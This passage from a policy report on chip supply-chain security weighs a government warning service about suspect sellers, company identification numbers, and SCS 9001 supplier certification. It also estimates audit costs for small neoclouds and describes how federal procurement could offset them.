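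The main objection is that an answer could warn a suspect or ruin an innocent company that has no chance to reply. But secrecy isn't always necessary. Defense investigators told GAO that they only occasionally had to delay a counterfeit report to protect a case. BIS could limit the service to vetted companies, give no reasons, and make each warning expire unless an official renewed it. A company that lost business would also need a way to appeal.

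At the January workshop, the group discussing government needs suggested the more modest measure of requiring companies in the chip supply chain to identify themselves with standard organisation numbers. This would make it harder for one seller to pose as two, but a new front company could still register.

#### Third-party certification

An independent auditor could certify that a supplier manages these risks properly. SCS 9001, a standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), already covers supplier assessment, purchasing controls, component tracing and incident response. Regan recommends the standard but works for TIA.

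One certificate could replace separate audits by each customer, but it would cover only a company's procedures, which insiders can work around. Small companies would also pay proportionally more. If an audit cost $100,000, it would add 1.5% to the cost of a neocloud's 200 GPUs but 0.03% to the cost of 10,000 GPUs.

Government purchasing could help with the cost. Rekhi, Goren and Guo suggest in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* that suitable procurement requirements and pilot programs could lower the economic barriers to hardware with a traceable history. For example, a federal agency could pay more for computing from a certified neocloud, whose private customers would also benefit from the certification audit.
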